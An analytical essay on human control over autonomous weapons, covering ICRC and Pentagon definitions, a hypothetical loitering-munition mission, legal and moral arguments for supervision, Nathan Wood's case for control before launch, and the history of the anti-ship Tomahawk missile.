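# Human control over autonomous weapons after 2030 and the risk that launched systems exceed their limits

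## What it means to control a weapon after launch

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Mines fit this definition, as do the automatic guns, first developed in the 1970s, that defend warships against incoming missiles. Many existing systems stay in one place or protect the ship or vehicle that carries them, usually with an operator close by. Militaries plan aircraft, submarines and missiles for the 2030s that would search for targets far from their operators, with little or no radio contact. People could control such weapons only through the decisions they made before launch and any commands that could still reach the weapons afterwards.

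The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, describes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) how an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target. Its sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The system compares the readings with a target profile, a general description of the kind of object to hit, and a match triggers the attack. "Selecting" a target means only this matching, which doesn't require artificial intelligence. The person who activated the weapon knows the profile but not which object will match it, or exactly when and where.

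The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this kind, has a similar definition, and it counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. Government experts in Geneva have drafted a characterisation of their own, which the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urges states not to weaken. (The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which those experts meet.)

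### A piloted drone, a homing missile and a weapon that searches

Human control is easy to identify in a remotely piloted drone because a person watches through its camera, picks the target and fires. The aircraft may steer itself for most of the flight, but the ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it can navigate by itself or lock on to a target that someone has already defined.

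Homing missiles are harder to classify. A pilot who fires a "fire and forget" missile at a particular ship cannot control it afterwards, but most definitions of autonomous weapons exclude it because a person chose the ship. Militaries had used homing missiles for over 70 years when the Washington think tank CNAS (2015) briefed treaty delegates on how they differ from autonomous weapons. The seeker in the missile's nose generally has a narrow field of view and little ability to wait for another target to appear. The U.S. Department of Defense classes these missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews fire them so that only the chosen target is likely to be in view when the seeker switches on.

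A loitering munition flies a search pattern over an area, looking for any target of a general class, such as enemy radars, and destroys itself in the attack. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the human-factors researcher Schraagen objects to making too much of the difference between this and a homing missile, because people set the parameters for both and neither has unlimited autonomy. He is right about that, but the pilot who launched the homing missile approved an attack on a particular ship, while the loitering munition's crew approved only a class of target and an area to search.

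What the Pentagon calls a "specific target group" falls between the two. The term covers a particular formation of tanks, but not a particular model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, the directive leaves it unclear whether anyone has chosen those targets.

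### One mission from design to end

In this hypothetical mission, a brigade believes that an enemy air-defence radar is hidden somewhere in a 10 km by 10 km area and wants to send a loitering munition to find and destroy it. The steps below broadly follow the phases in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC.

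Years before the mission, engineers determined what a crew could control by choosing the sensors, the limits a crew could set, and whether to include an abort command. Testers then tried the weapon in different conditions, and lawyers reviewed it. People can still change anything at this stage, with or without a radio link, but they don't yet know about the brigade or its radar. Testing also has limits. Boulanin and colleagues argue that complete predictability is technically impossible because engineers cannot foresee behaviour in every situation, and that control during design cannot replace judgement about a specific attack.

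On the day, the brigade's planners set the mission parameters. The target is the signal of one type of radar, and the area is the square minus a ring around a hospital. The munition may search for ninety minutes and attack once. If the time runs out or it crosses the boundary, it must destroy itself in the air. A larger square or a longer search improves the odds of finding the radar, but also increases the risk of encountering something nobody has thought of. In the ICRC's reading of the law, the commander must judge before launch whether every strike that anything in the square could trigger during those ninety minutes would be lawful. The planners can also control the surroundings, by closing a road or keeping their own troops out.

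The brigade can cancel at any point before launch. After launch, the crew can change the weapon's parameters only if it has a working link. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it or when something triggers it. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, because there may be no human judgement between activation and the strike.

The communications link matters most while the munition is searching for a target. With a link, the crew can shrink the search area or call the munition off if a column of refugees appears on the road. A crew without one may still be able to watch the area through another drone, but if it sees something going wrong, it can do little more than warn people to get out of the way.

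Links also differ in capacity. CNAS estimated that a person could authorise a newly found target over a connection about as fast as a 1990s dial-up modem, which makes it easier to keep a person involved under jamming. Boulanin and colleagues set a higher requirement, with enough capacity for raw sensor data so that the operator has direct visual contact. A link that can carry an approval may not carry enough data for the operator to know what they are approving.

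When the munition finds a match, an operator with a link may be able to approve the attack, veto it or break it off. The delay between a command and its execution can range from milliseconds to minutes. If the final dive takes fifteen seconds, a command delayed by one minute takes effect too late to stop the strike. Without a link, the munition attacks when it finds a match, and the operator cannot stop it for a reason that nobody programmed into it.

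If the munition finds no radar, a connected crew can bring it home or extend the search. Without a connection, the preset rule ends the mission. The U.S. Department of Defense requires a weapon that cannot keep to its time and area limits to either break off the engagement or get further input from its operator. In radio silence, it can only break off. Afterwards, analysts can study what happened and engineers can correct the software for the next mission.

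### In, on and off the loop

Arguments about human control usually use three labels. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve the attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks without waiting for approval, but a person can watch and stop it. With a human off the loop (or "out of" it, in CNAS's wording), no person is involved in the attack after activation.

Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised category. Under this match, a fire-and-forget missile would have a human in the loop because it is semi-autonomous, even though no one can stop it after launch. American policy doesn't rest on these labels. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the human-in-the-loop requirement that Pentagon officials and others often cite does not exist. The Pentagon's directive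 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Many critics prefer "meaningful human control", a disputed standard under which people must understand, limit and answer for a weapon's use of force.

A label may also describe a weapon's current orders more than its capabilities. The arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts a person in the loop. According to the same account, the drone could carry out the whole sequence alone. A new order could therefore move the drone from one category to another without any visible change to the aircraft.

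A label such as "in the loop" is informative only if one also knows how long the person has to act, what they can see, and whether the stop command works. An operator who has a few seconds per target and approves whatever the screen offers is only nominally in the loop. Boulanin and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and say that such a weapon may in effect be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes rubber-stamping more likely. The bias gets worse as machines get better, because people who find a system reliable turn their attention elsewhere.

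An operator may see anything from live video of a vehicle and the people around it to a moving symbol on a radar display. CNAS notes that the crews of existing defensive systems have physical access to them and can disable them by hand if the software stops responding. Operators have no such access to an uncrewed submarine on patrol.

Staffing gives a rough idea of how much a label can hide. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people that safe operation of robots requires:

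$$N_h = N_v + N_p + 1$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of humans, $N_v$ is the number of vehicles and $N_p$ is the number of payloads on them. The extra person is a safety officer. Eight drones with one payload each would need 17 people. According to Just Security, Anduril advertises teams of autonomous systems under a single operator. The formula dates from 2010, and better software may have made it too cautious. But a crew of 17 and a crew of one would both count as "on the loop".

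### Two ways for an attack to go wrong

In the brigade example, the munition detects the right type of radar inside the square after seventy minutes, dives and destroys it. A neighbouring unit had captured that radar in the morning and was testing it. This is an error within parameters, because the munition kept to its area, time limit, target type and single attack but hit something its commander did not intend.

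In a second run of the mission, the munition loses its satellite signal after ten minutes and begins to estimate its position from speed and heading. Wind pushes it off course, but its estimate does not account for the drift. It strikes a radar of the right type well outside the square, on the far side of a border. This is a departure from parameters, meaning that the weapon acted outside its set limits. The self-destruct rule did not prevent the strike because it relied on the same wrong position.

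The U.S. Department of Defense uses "unintended engagement" both for strikes within a weapon's set limits and for strikes outside them. It also defines "failure" broadly enough to include human error, coding mistakes, jamming and unanticipated situations. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. After the first strike, engineers could take apart an identical munition and find nothing wrong with it. The brigade needed to set a smaller square, shorten the search or call its neighbours. A smaller square would have done little to prevent the second strike, because the weapon was not staying within its assigned square.

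Departures can have four kinds of cause:

- A fault is a breakdown or coding mistake in the weapon itself, such as a timer that never runs out.
- Lost navigation means that the weapon's computed position is wrong, so that its area limits apply to the wrong ground.
- Enemy interference includes jamming, false navigation signals and hacking.
- Learned behaviour comes from software that engineers trained on examples instead of writing out rule by rule, and that acts in a way none of them specified.

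The ICRC is especially concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation, because they may apply force in circumstances that their users did not foresee. It considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature, which would already make them illegal.

These causes overlap, since an enemy jammer can make a weapon lose navigation. An enemy can also cause an error within parameters. A decoy that emits the right signal in the right place will draw an attack from a weapon working exactly as its crew set it.

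### Three legal duties and an open dispute

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and they cannot hand those duties to a machine. Under the duty of distinction, they may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They may not target soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have left them defenceless, or civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The duty of precautions requires them to do what they feasibly can to spare civilians.

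All of this depends on facts that change. In the ICRC's example, a civilian vehicle that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it carries them, whereas a tank is far less likely to change its status. Someone watching the vehicle can wait and see who climbs out, but the brigade has to judge at launch whether it will be a lawful target when the strike comes, which may be ninety minutes later. The ICRC gives this delay as one of its reasons for human control.

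Governments disagree about whether existing law is enough to govern the use of these weapons. According to CNAS, militaries are attracted to them because they are fast, can fight on when communications fail, and might otherwise be built first by rivals. Boulanin and colleagues report that some military experts see no use for a weapon without any human control, because commanders would always want some. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and that restricts the rest. In October 2026, according to the Turkish outlet Anews, 163 states backed a call at the United Nations to negotiate an instrument regulating autonomous weapons. Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, have opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules. The CCW works by consensus, and its review conference in November 2026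 gave the Geneva experts two more years without deciding whether the result will be binding. Suppliers have also entered the dispute. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

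## The Red Cross proposal and the reasons given for human control

The ICRC wants a treaty based on the position it published in May 2021 (ICRC, 2021). The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. It would limit what other autonomous weapons attack, how long and over what area they operate, and the scale of their use. A person would have to be able to supervise these weapons, intervene and switch them off. The ICRC (2026) has repeated that it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

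### How the proposal changed between 2021 and 2026

The ICRC made some of its proposed limits stricter between 2021 and 2025. In 2021 it gave "military objectives by nature" only as an example of a limit on targets. These are objects whose ordinary function is military, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A hotel, by contrast, becomes a military objective only while troops are using it. The ICRC's position paper of December 2025 would let autonomous weapons attack only military objectives by nature. It also turned a second example from 2021, using the weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, into a general rule.

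The paper's supervision requirement is more flexible and applies only "to the maximum extent feasible". Where supervision isn't feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself. An unsupervised weapon could therefore be legal under this proposal if it were predictable, targeted only objects such as warships, and operated briefly in a small area without civilians.

By August 2026 the Geneva experts had a draft that included much of the first ban but did not mention the second. They had also removed the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature, which was still in their December 2025 text. In its working paper, the ICRC asked them to add the second ban and restore the restriction. Its wording for the ban would cover any autonomous weapon triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The ICRC also raised risks beyond the battlefield, where police forces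 might adopt weapons that target people, and armed groups or criminals might acquire or modify them. Even without these changes, the ICRC (2026) considered the draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations.

The ICRC models its proposal on the history of landmine law. States first restricted mines in 1980. In 1996 they added duties to fence and monitor minefields and limits on how long mines could stay active. Most states then decided that these measures were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997, while leaving anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC argues that bans work best before armies have fielded a weapon, as with blinding lasers, because military powers are reluctant to give up weapons their rivals might keep.

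### Legal judgements and facts that change after launch

The ICRC's main argument is legal, and it has four steps:

1. The people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful.
2. Whether it is lawful depends on the facts at the time and place of the strike.
3. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, and the facts may change before it does.
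4. They can therefore judge the attack only by judging every possible strike in advance, which is feasible only if strict limits keep the possibilities few.

The argument is strongest for weapons that target people. A soldier's status can change within seconds, through surrender or a wound. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Governments also disagree about some signals. Canada and the United States treat a white flag as a wish to negotiate, whereas France and Belgium treat it as surrender. Civilians are no easier to classify, because their protection can depend on their motive, which no target profile can include. Someone who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps their protection, but someone who steals them to help the enemy loses it while they are taking part in the fighting.

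Target objects vary more in how closely they resemble civilian ones. A weapon that reacts to the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that targets the utility trucks enemy soldiers have borrowed may well attack the same model of truck full of refugees. The ICRC therefore wants targets restricted to objects that are military objectives by nature.

Proportionality is difficult to judge even when the target is certain, because both the expected civilian harm and the military advantage can change while the weapon is searching. A commander may assess several strikes together if they serve one finite operation, such as destroying an air-defence system radar by radar. Otherwise, the commander must be able to justify each strike separately.

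However, every weapon leaves some gap between decision and effect. People can walk into the path of an artillery shell after the gunner fires. The law requires commanders to consider what they can reasonably foresee and to take feasible precautions, not to be certain. An autonomous weapon might even do better than a shell, because its sensors examine the target moments before impact and it could abort the strike, though only for reasons its designers had anticipated. This argument refutes the claim that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, which the ICRC does not make, but not the claim that a longer gap and a less certain target call for tighter limits.

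The ICRC accepts that a rigorous legal review of each new weapon should already produce many of the limits it wants. It still considers a new treaty necessary because states read the existing rules differently, so their reviews would produce different limits.

### Who answers for a strike that nobody chose

In 2019 the states in the Geneva talks agreed that accountability for using weapons cannot pass to machines, as Boulanin and colleagues report. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that nobody may be accountable when these weapons are used. They assume that someone must answer for every use of force, and that people can fairly answer only for what they chose or could have foreseen. When a weapon picks a target that neither its commander nor its engineers chose or foresaw, there may be no one who can fairly be held accountable.

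Nathan Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, replies in detail in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*. He argues that a commander can control a weapon, and remain responsible for it, entirely through decisions made before launch. If he is right, the accountability argument fails for many weapons with no human on the loop, and part of the legal argument weakens.

### Wood's case for control before launch

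The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who wanted people to control "individual attacks". Wood considers this requirement "a ban in disguise". It would outlaw missile defences that must react faster than a person can, and possibly ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads over an area, since nobody controls where each one lands.

He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between a "policy loop", in which people set the rules the weapon will follow, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that people need to be in the policy loop but don't need to be in the firing loop.

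His main example is a weapon that hunts tanks using radar, engine sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its commander can deal with that weakness in several ways. Hardware imposes the crudest limits. For example, a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. The commander can also keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when tanks may be moving but farmers are asleep. The commander can also set what counts as a target, for instance by requiring several sensors to agree, raising the confidence threshold or loading a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must not attack. Together, these choices narrow the possible outcomes to something close to what the commander wants.

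Wood calls a weapon used in this way "will-extending". Suppose it hits a bulldozer anyway. The commander knew this could happen and accepted the risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may be inside. The soldier controls the grenade, though not all of its effects, and is responsible for throwing it.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set a stricter standard. They hold that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and if its actions can be traced to someone with a proper moral understanding of them. They conclude that autonomous weapons fail the first condition. Wood answers with the example of a thermostat that keeps his office comfortable for him. On a day when he wears a thick sweater, it cools the room, and a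 visiting colleague with a medical condition falls ill. The thermostat could not respond to the colleague's condition, but Wood says that it was under his control and that he was at fault for not thinking ahead. He says this would be true even if he could change the setting only in the early morning.

His argument holds only if users act in good faith and understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do. The weapon must operate within a limited time and area and must not learn in the field. Precautions must increase with the distance between launch and strike. He says he isn't making a positive case for using such weapons.

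These conditions bring Wood close to the ICRC, which would also restrict time and area and would probably ban weapons that learn after launch. They disagree about what to do when supervision is possible. The ICRC argues that instructions given before an attack are not enough, because the law also requires people to do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If another weapon would allow someone to step in, the commander may have to use that one. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military site Grounded Curiosity, likewise argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. Wood shows that a commander can be responsible without being able to intervene, but this doesn't excuse a commander who gave up a feasible chance to prevent harm.

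Wood and the ICRC also mean different things by control. According to Wood, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of it and is using it criminally. To show that control is missing, the ICRC compares using an unpredictable autonomous weapon to firing blindly. Under a concept as broad as Wood's, showing that a weapon is under control does little to settle whether anyone should launch it.

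His account also assumes that the weapon keeps to its limits. He writes that if someone programs it to switch itself off after an hour, we may assume that it will, barring a mechanical malfunction. His case is therefore strongest for errors the weapon makes within its limits. The brigade that destroyed a captured radar can be held responsible because it could have called its neighbours first. A weapon that drifts over a border has left the limits through which its commander controlled it. If the crew knew that it drifted without a satellite signal, they are still responsible for launching it under those conditions. If nobody told them, the responsibility lies with the engineers, testers or officials who approved it, and it may be hard to find one person among them who could have foreseen the strike.

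### A ten-day search in a changing area

The brigade's munition searched 100 square kilometres for an hour and a half. Imagine instead an aircraft that searches an area of 100 km by 100 km for ten days without contact. Suppose that objects which match the target profile, but which the commander would not want to hit, appear at a steady rate $\lambda$ per square kilometre per hour. The expected number over an area $A$ and a time $T$ is

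$$N = \lambda A T$$

If the brigade's planners had accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an object appearing, the expected number at the same rate would be 16 during the longer mission, because its area multiplied by its duration is 16,000 times as large. The aircraft might not find them all, but under the ICRC's interpretation the commander must consider every strike that any of them could trigger. Assuming a constant rate also understates the risk of the longer mission, since the intelligence behind the target profile gets older every day.

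Wood could correctly answer that this mission breaks his own rule about narrow limits. The thermostat example shows why he needs that rule. He was at fault because he knew that his colleague was coming. If the colleague had arrived unannounced, the room would still have been cold, but Wood would not have forgotten anything. Similarly, much of what enters the area over ten days arrives without warning.

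Some long missions can pass this test. In a stretch of ocean where nothing else sounds like an enemy submarine, $\lambda$ may stay close to zero for weeks. But if the two sides agree to a ceasefire on the fourth day, the commander no longer wants to hit any enemy submarine in the area. An attack would then be an error within parameters, because the weapon would still be obeying all its limits.

One remedy is to divide the mission into short periods, with the weapon stopping after each one unless a person renews its permission. This needs little communication, but an enemy who can jam the signal can stop the weapon, so the commander loses some of the advantage of having a weapon that can operate under jamming.

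### People who only appear to be in control

Putting a person back in the firing loop does not guarantee control either. Wood makes this point about decision support systems, which sift intelligence and recommend targets to an analyst. The analyst makes the final choice, but sees the recommendation first, and it influences everything they consider afterwards. Automation bias can then lead them to defer to the software. Wood says that people who do so have become "meat-robots pressing buttons". He calls such software "will-offloading", and argues that an analyst who defers to it has less control than a commander who plans an attack carefully and then loses contact with the weapon.

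The objection can also apply to the policy loop, because a commander who accepts a search area and confidence threshold suggested by planning software may have no more control than the analyst. Wood would say that such a commander fails his test of competence. That reply is consistent, but it means that a record of who set the limits doesn't prove that anyone used judgement in setting them.

Supporters of supervision can reply that nominal control is a reason to design better supervision. Grounded Curiosity suggests that weapons may have to operate at human speed, and that training must cover the weapon and the place where it will operate. This is a reasonable answer where time allows, but it does not help a ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile, and elsewhere it gives up the speed that attracts militaries to autonomy. American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft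 in 2003 even though people were at the controls.

### Whether a machine should decide on a human death

The moral argument does not depend on accidents. In a report for the RCRC Conference (2022), the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement objected that autonomous weapons would replace human decisions about life and death with sensors, software and machine processes. Humanitarian agencies fear the loss of human agency, human dignity and moral responsibility, according to L'Osservatorio's summary of an ICRC meeting on ethics. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly described machines that target people as a "moral red line". Their appeal did not call for a blanket ban, according to the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

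The argument depends on two premises. One is that nobody may kill a person unless someone capable of moral judgement has decided that this person may be killed. The other is that matching a body to a target profile is not such a decision.

Wood rejects the claim that machines "decide" who lives and dies. In his account, a machine only carries out a process, and the person who launched it made the decision. Soldiers also kill people whom nobody has considered individually, as when they shell a trench. A defender of the moral argument can answer that the gunner at least decided to fire at the people in that trench at that moment. The two sides then disagree about whether a general decision, such as to attack every armed man in a valley tonight, is a decision about each man who dies. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about that, and better engineering will not settle it.

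Even if the argument is sound, it does not match the ICRC's distinction between targeting people and targeting objects. An autonomous anti-tank weapon also kills a crew whom nobody considered individually. Boulanin and colleagues say that ethical concerns may demand extra constraints, especially for weapons directed against people. But a rule about target profiles would protect a soldier on foot and not one in a tank. The legal argument explains this difference better, because a tank's status changes less often than a soldier's.

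### What commanders want, and the proposal to speak of "command"

Commanders use force for a purpose, and the purpose can change after launch. Suppose the brigade's intelligence officers learn to read the enemy radar's signals and now want it intact. An officer who hears this will leave the radar alone, but a munition out of contact will still destroy it. The strike would be legal and accurate but would harm the side that launched it. This argument appeals to military self-interest, so it should persuade officers who have little patience for the moral one.

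But commanders lose touch with human subordinates too, and Western armies have built a doctrine around this. Under "mission command", which goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, a commander explains what to achieve and why, sets the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to subordinates. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending this approach to machines. They consider the concept of "control" limiting because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. The Geneva experts have already moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

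The proposal relies on the distinction between command and control in Australian military doctrine. Command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower and covers authority over part of what subordinate units do and responsibility for carrying out orders. A commander could therefore give up close control of a machine and still be accountable for it. Hepworth and colleagues describe mission command through four functions: establishing intent, assigning roles and relationships, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress.

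A weapon out of contact can have rules and constraints, but nobody can fully monitor its progress. Conveying intent to it is even harder. Doctrine defines intent as the purpose, method and end state of an operation, and subordinates rely on it to act sensibly when their orders no longer fit the situation. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. Subordinates also have a duty to use "disciplined initiative", which may mean doing something their orders did not foresee. A weapon that did the same through learned behaviour could be departing from its parameters, and the ICRC's proposal would probably ban a weapon capable of this as unpredictable.

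"Command" describes the commander's continuing responsibility well. Using the term does not rebut the argument from intent, because mission command works when subordinates understand why they received an order, and today's target profiles contain no reasons.

### Unintended attacks and escalation

The ICRC lists conflict escalation among the dangers of losing human control. The munition that drifted over a border shows how this could happen. The country it struck cannot easily tell a navigation failure from a deliberate attack. The side that launched the munition may not know what happened either. If it has launched several, it cannot recall the others while it explains. The struck country may fear another strike and retaliate before it has the facts.

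Human crews also cross borders and fire by mistake, and governments can contain the results. An uncrewed weapon does not panic or seek revenge, and if the enemy shoots it down, no crew member dies. Blaming a malfunction might also give both governments a way to back down. But governments could use the same excuse for deliberate attacks, which makes it less believable when it is true. Both sides of this argument rely on guesses about how governments behave under pressure, so it is weaker than the legal argument. It is still a reason to be especially careful with weapons near the borders of countries that are not fighting.

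### If the weapon never failed

In an interview with the campaign group SafeGround (2025), a speaker giving the ICRC's perspective said that the consequences of autonomous weapons are always somewhat unpredictable, even without malfunctions, because the user does not choose the specific target, time or place. Whether this objection still applies to a perfectly reliable weapon depends on what "reliable" means.

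Suppose first that the weapon never leaves its parameters and never mistakes one object for another. The legal argument still holds almost entirely, since a borrowed truck can return to civilian use while the weapon is searching for it. The argument from command also holds, because an accurate weapon will still destroy a radar that its own side now wants intact. The accountability argument is much weaker, because someone always set the limits, and Wood's account explains what that person is responsible for. The risk of escalation from drifting or broken weapons disappears, but a strike after a ceasefire could still restart a war.

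If the weapon could also judge whether a strike is lawful as well as the best human lawyer on the spot, including whether a soldier means to surrender, civilians and wounded soldiers would be at least as safe as under human control. The legal argument would then serve no practical purpose. The law would still assign the judgement to people, but states could change the law. The arguments from command and escalation would remain, since a lawful strike may still be unwanted, though a working radio link would address much of both. The moral argument would still apply in full. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would not cover such a weapon, and its proposed ban on weapons that target people would have to rest mainly on the claim that a machine should not make that decision, however good its judgement.

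## Two missiles that search for their own targets

Militaries first used weapons that steer themselves towards a target in combat in 1943. That May, the American military began attacking German submarines with the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that used underwater microphones to follow a submarine's noise, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). German U-boats also had an acoustic torpedo that year. It could home in on the propeller of the submarine that had fired it, and Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) reports that two U-boats sank this way in December 1943 and January 1944. The German navy responded by having the torpedo start homing only after it had run 400 metres and having crews dive and go silent as soon as they had fired. These limits protected the submarine but did not make the torpedo better at telling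 ships apart, and Allied ships soon exploited this by towing noisy decoys.

### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy kept the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile in service from 1982 to 1994, by Scharre's dates, to hit Soviet warships far beyond the horizon. It never fired the missile in combat. The land-attack Tomahawk follows a set route to a fixed point, but a ship may move before the missile arrives, so the anti-ship version had to search for its target.

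No sensor on the launching ship could find a target 250 nautical miles away. The Navy therefore built a network that combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and direction-finders, and estimated where each ship had gone since the last report. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a blog article based mostly on the work of the naval historian Norman Friedman, says the information usually reached the launching ship in less than an hour, down from several hours in the early 1970s. Planners then chose a route on which the missile would probably detect the intended ship and no merchant ships.

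The missile flew low over the water and switched on its radar at a programmed distance. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a reference article on the missile's versions, the missile then flew a winding path. One receiver scanned for enemy radar signals, and the missile's own radar locked on to a ship after detecting one. If there was no target at the end of the planned flight, CNAS writes, the missile searched the area the ship could have reached at top speed since launch.

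The target profile therefore combined the radar echo, which showed that something was a ship, with the ship's own radar signals, which could show what kind it was. The signals were much more informative, but the missile could use them only if the ship was transmitting. Planners could expect most warships to switch on their radars when they detected an incoming missile. Naval Gazing also mentions reports that the receiver recognised only the height-finding radar of the Moskva class, of which the Soviet Union built two ships. If those reports are right, the missile relied almost entirely on the echo against any other ship.

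The crew could not update the missile after launch, and Scharre's account describes no way to recall it. If it found no ship, the Navy had wasted a missile. It could fly about 450 nautical miles, but the need to search reduced its effective range to about 250. At its published speed of 550 miles per hour, the remaining 200 nautical miles would allow about 25 minutes of searching.

Like the drones sent after scattered tanks, the missile is hard to classify. An officer fired it at a particular ship, but once it began searching, it could target any ship that matched the profile.

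### How far the target could move

The size of the search area depends on how old the sighting is when the missile arrives. If the ship's top speed is $v$, the sighting reached the crew after a delay $d$, and the missile flies a distance $R$ at speed $u$, then the ship is somewhere inside a circle of radius

$$r = v\left(d + \frac{R}{u}\right)$$

A US Navy training manual gives the anti-ship Tomahawk a range of 250 nautical miles and a speed of about 550 miles per hour, so a flight to full range took about 31 minutes. A warship travelling at an assumed 30 knots would cover almost 16 nautical miles (29 km) in that time. Even if the ship was sighted at the moment of launch, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,650 square kilometres when the missile arrived.

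If the sighting was an hour old, the radius grows to 85 km and the area to about 22,500 square kilometres. If merchant ships are spread evenly over the sea, the larger circle contains 8.5 times as many of them. With the same delay, doubling the missile's speed only reduces the radius to 70 km, while removing the delay reduces it to 29 km. The Navy's work on its reporting network was therefore very important.

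These figures are a worst case, calculated as if the planners knew nothing about the ship's course. They usually had an estimate of it, so the ship was much more likely to be in some parts of the circle than in others. But a captain who knew American aircraft had seen the ship had good reason to change course.

### Why the Navy withdrew it

Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire" and told Scharre that he had a "lack of confidence in how the targeting picture would change" during the flight. A wide search made up for outdated information, but it also made the missile more likely to encounter a merchant ship, which it could not reliably distinguish from a warship. Commanders might have accepted that risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but they were unlikely to get approval to fire in a lesser conflict.

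He also worried about wasting missiles, because they were expensive, he didn't have many, and he might have to fight the next day. However well the missile could search, he would have wanted to know that a target was there before launching. He would have wanted this even if there were no merchant ships in the area.

Naval Gazing describes a 1980s simulation in which the Navy's side fired 139 missiles. Only 17 (12%) hit the intended ship, while the Navy's goal was 90%. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships, and the other 61 presumably hit nothing. A commander at war with the whole Soviet fleet might have thought this a good result, since about half the missiles hit some enemy ship, but roughly one hit in ten was on a neutral ship. The hits on neutral ships would have been errors within parameters if the missiles kept to their search areas and the ships matched the profile.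 The figures come from a secondary account of a single simulation, and they cannot be turned into a general error rate without the number of neutral ships it included.

Filipoff criticizes the withdrawal in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2*. He writes that its supporters argued that the Navy probably could not find targets at the missile's full range, and that the seekers were unsuited to waters where enemies and non-combatants mixed. He calls both arguments ill-conceived. The Navy's other anti-ship missile, the Harpoon, reached only about 70 nautical miles, so even imperfect targeting for the Tomahawk would have been an improvement. He adds that NATO might have had to fight in crowded waters such as the Baltic anyway. He is persuasive about range, but his point about crowded waters shows only that the Navy might have had to accept the danger to merchant ships, not that the danger was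 any smaller.

Fear of hitting the wrong ship clearly made officers reluctant to fire the missile and was one of the arguments for withdrawing it, but it probably wasn't enough on its own. The Navy had known about the problem for years and kept the missile until the Soviet fleet it was built to fight was no longer a threat. After that, most of the conflicts the Navy could expect were the limited kind in which McGrath thought approval unlikely. The Navy also had a better use for the missiles. It had fired 288 land-attack Tomahawks in the 1991 Gulf War, and it had bought only about 600 of the anti-ship version, which it converted to attack targets on land.

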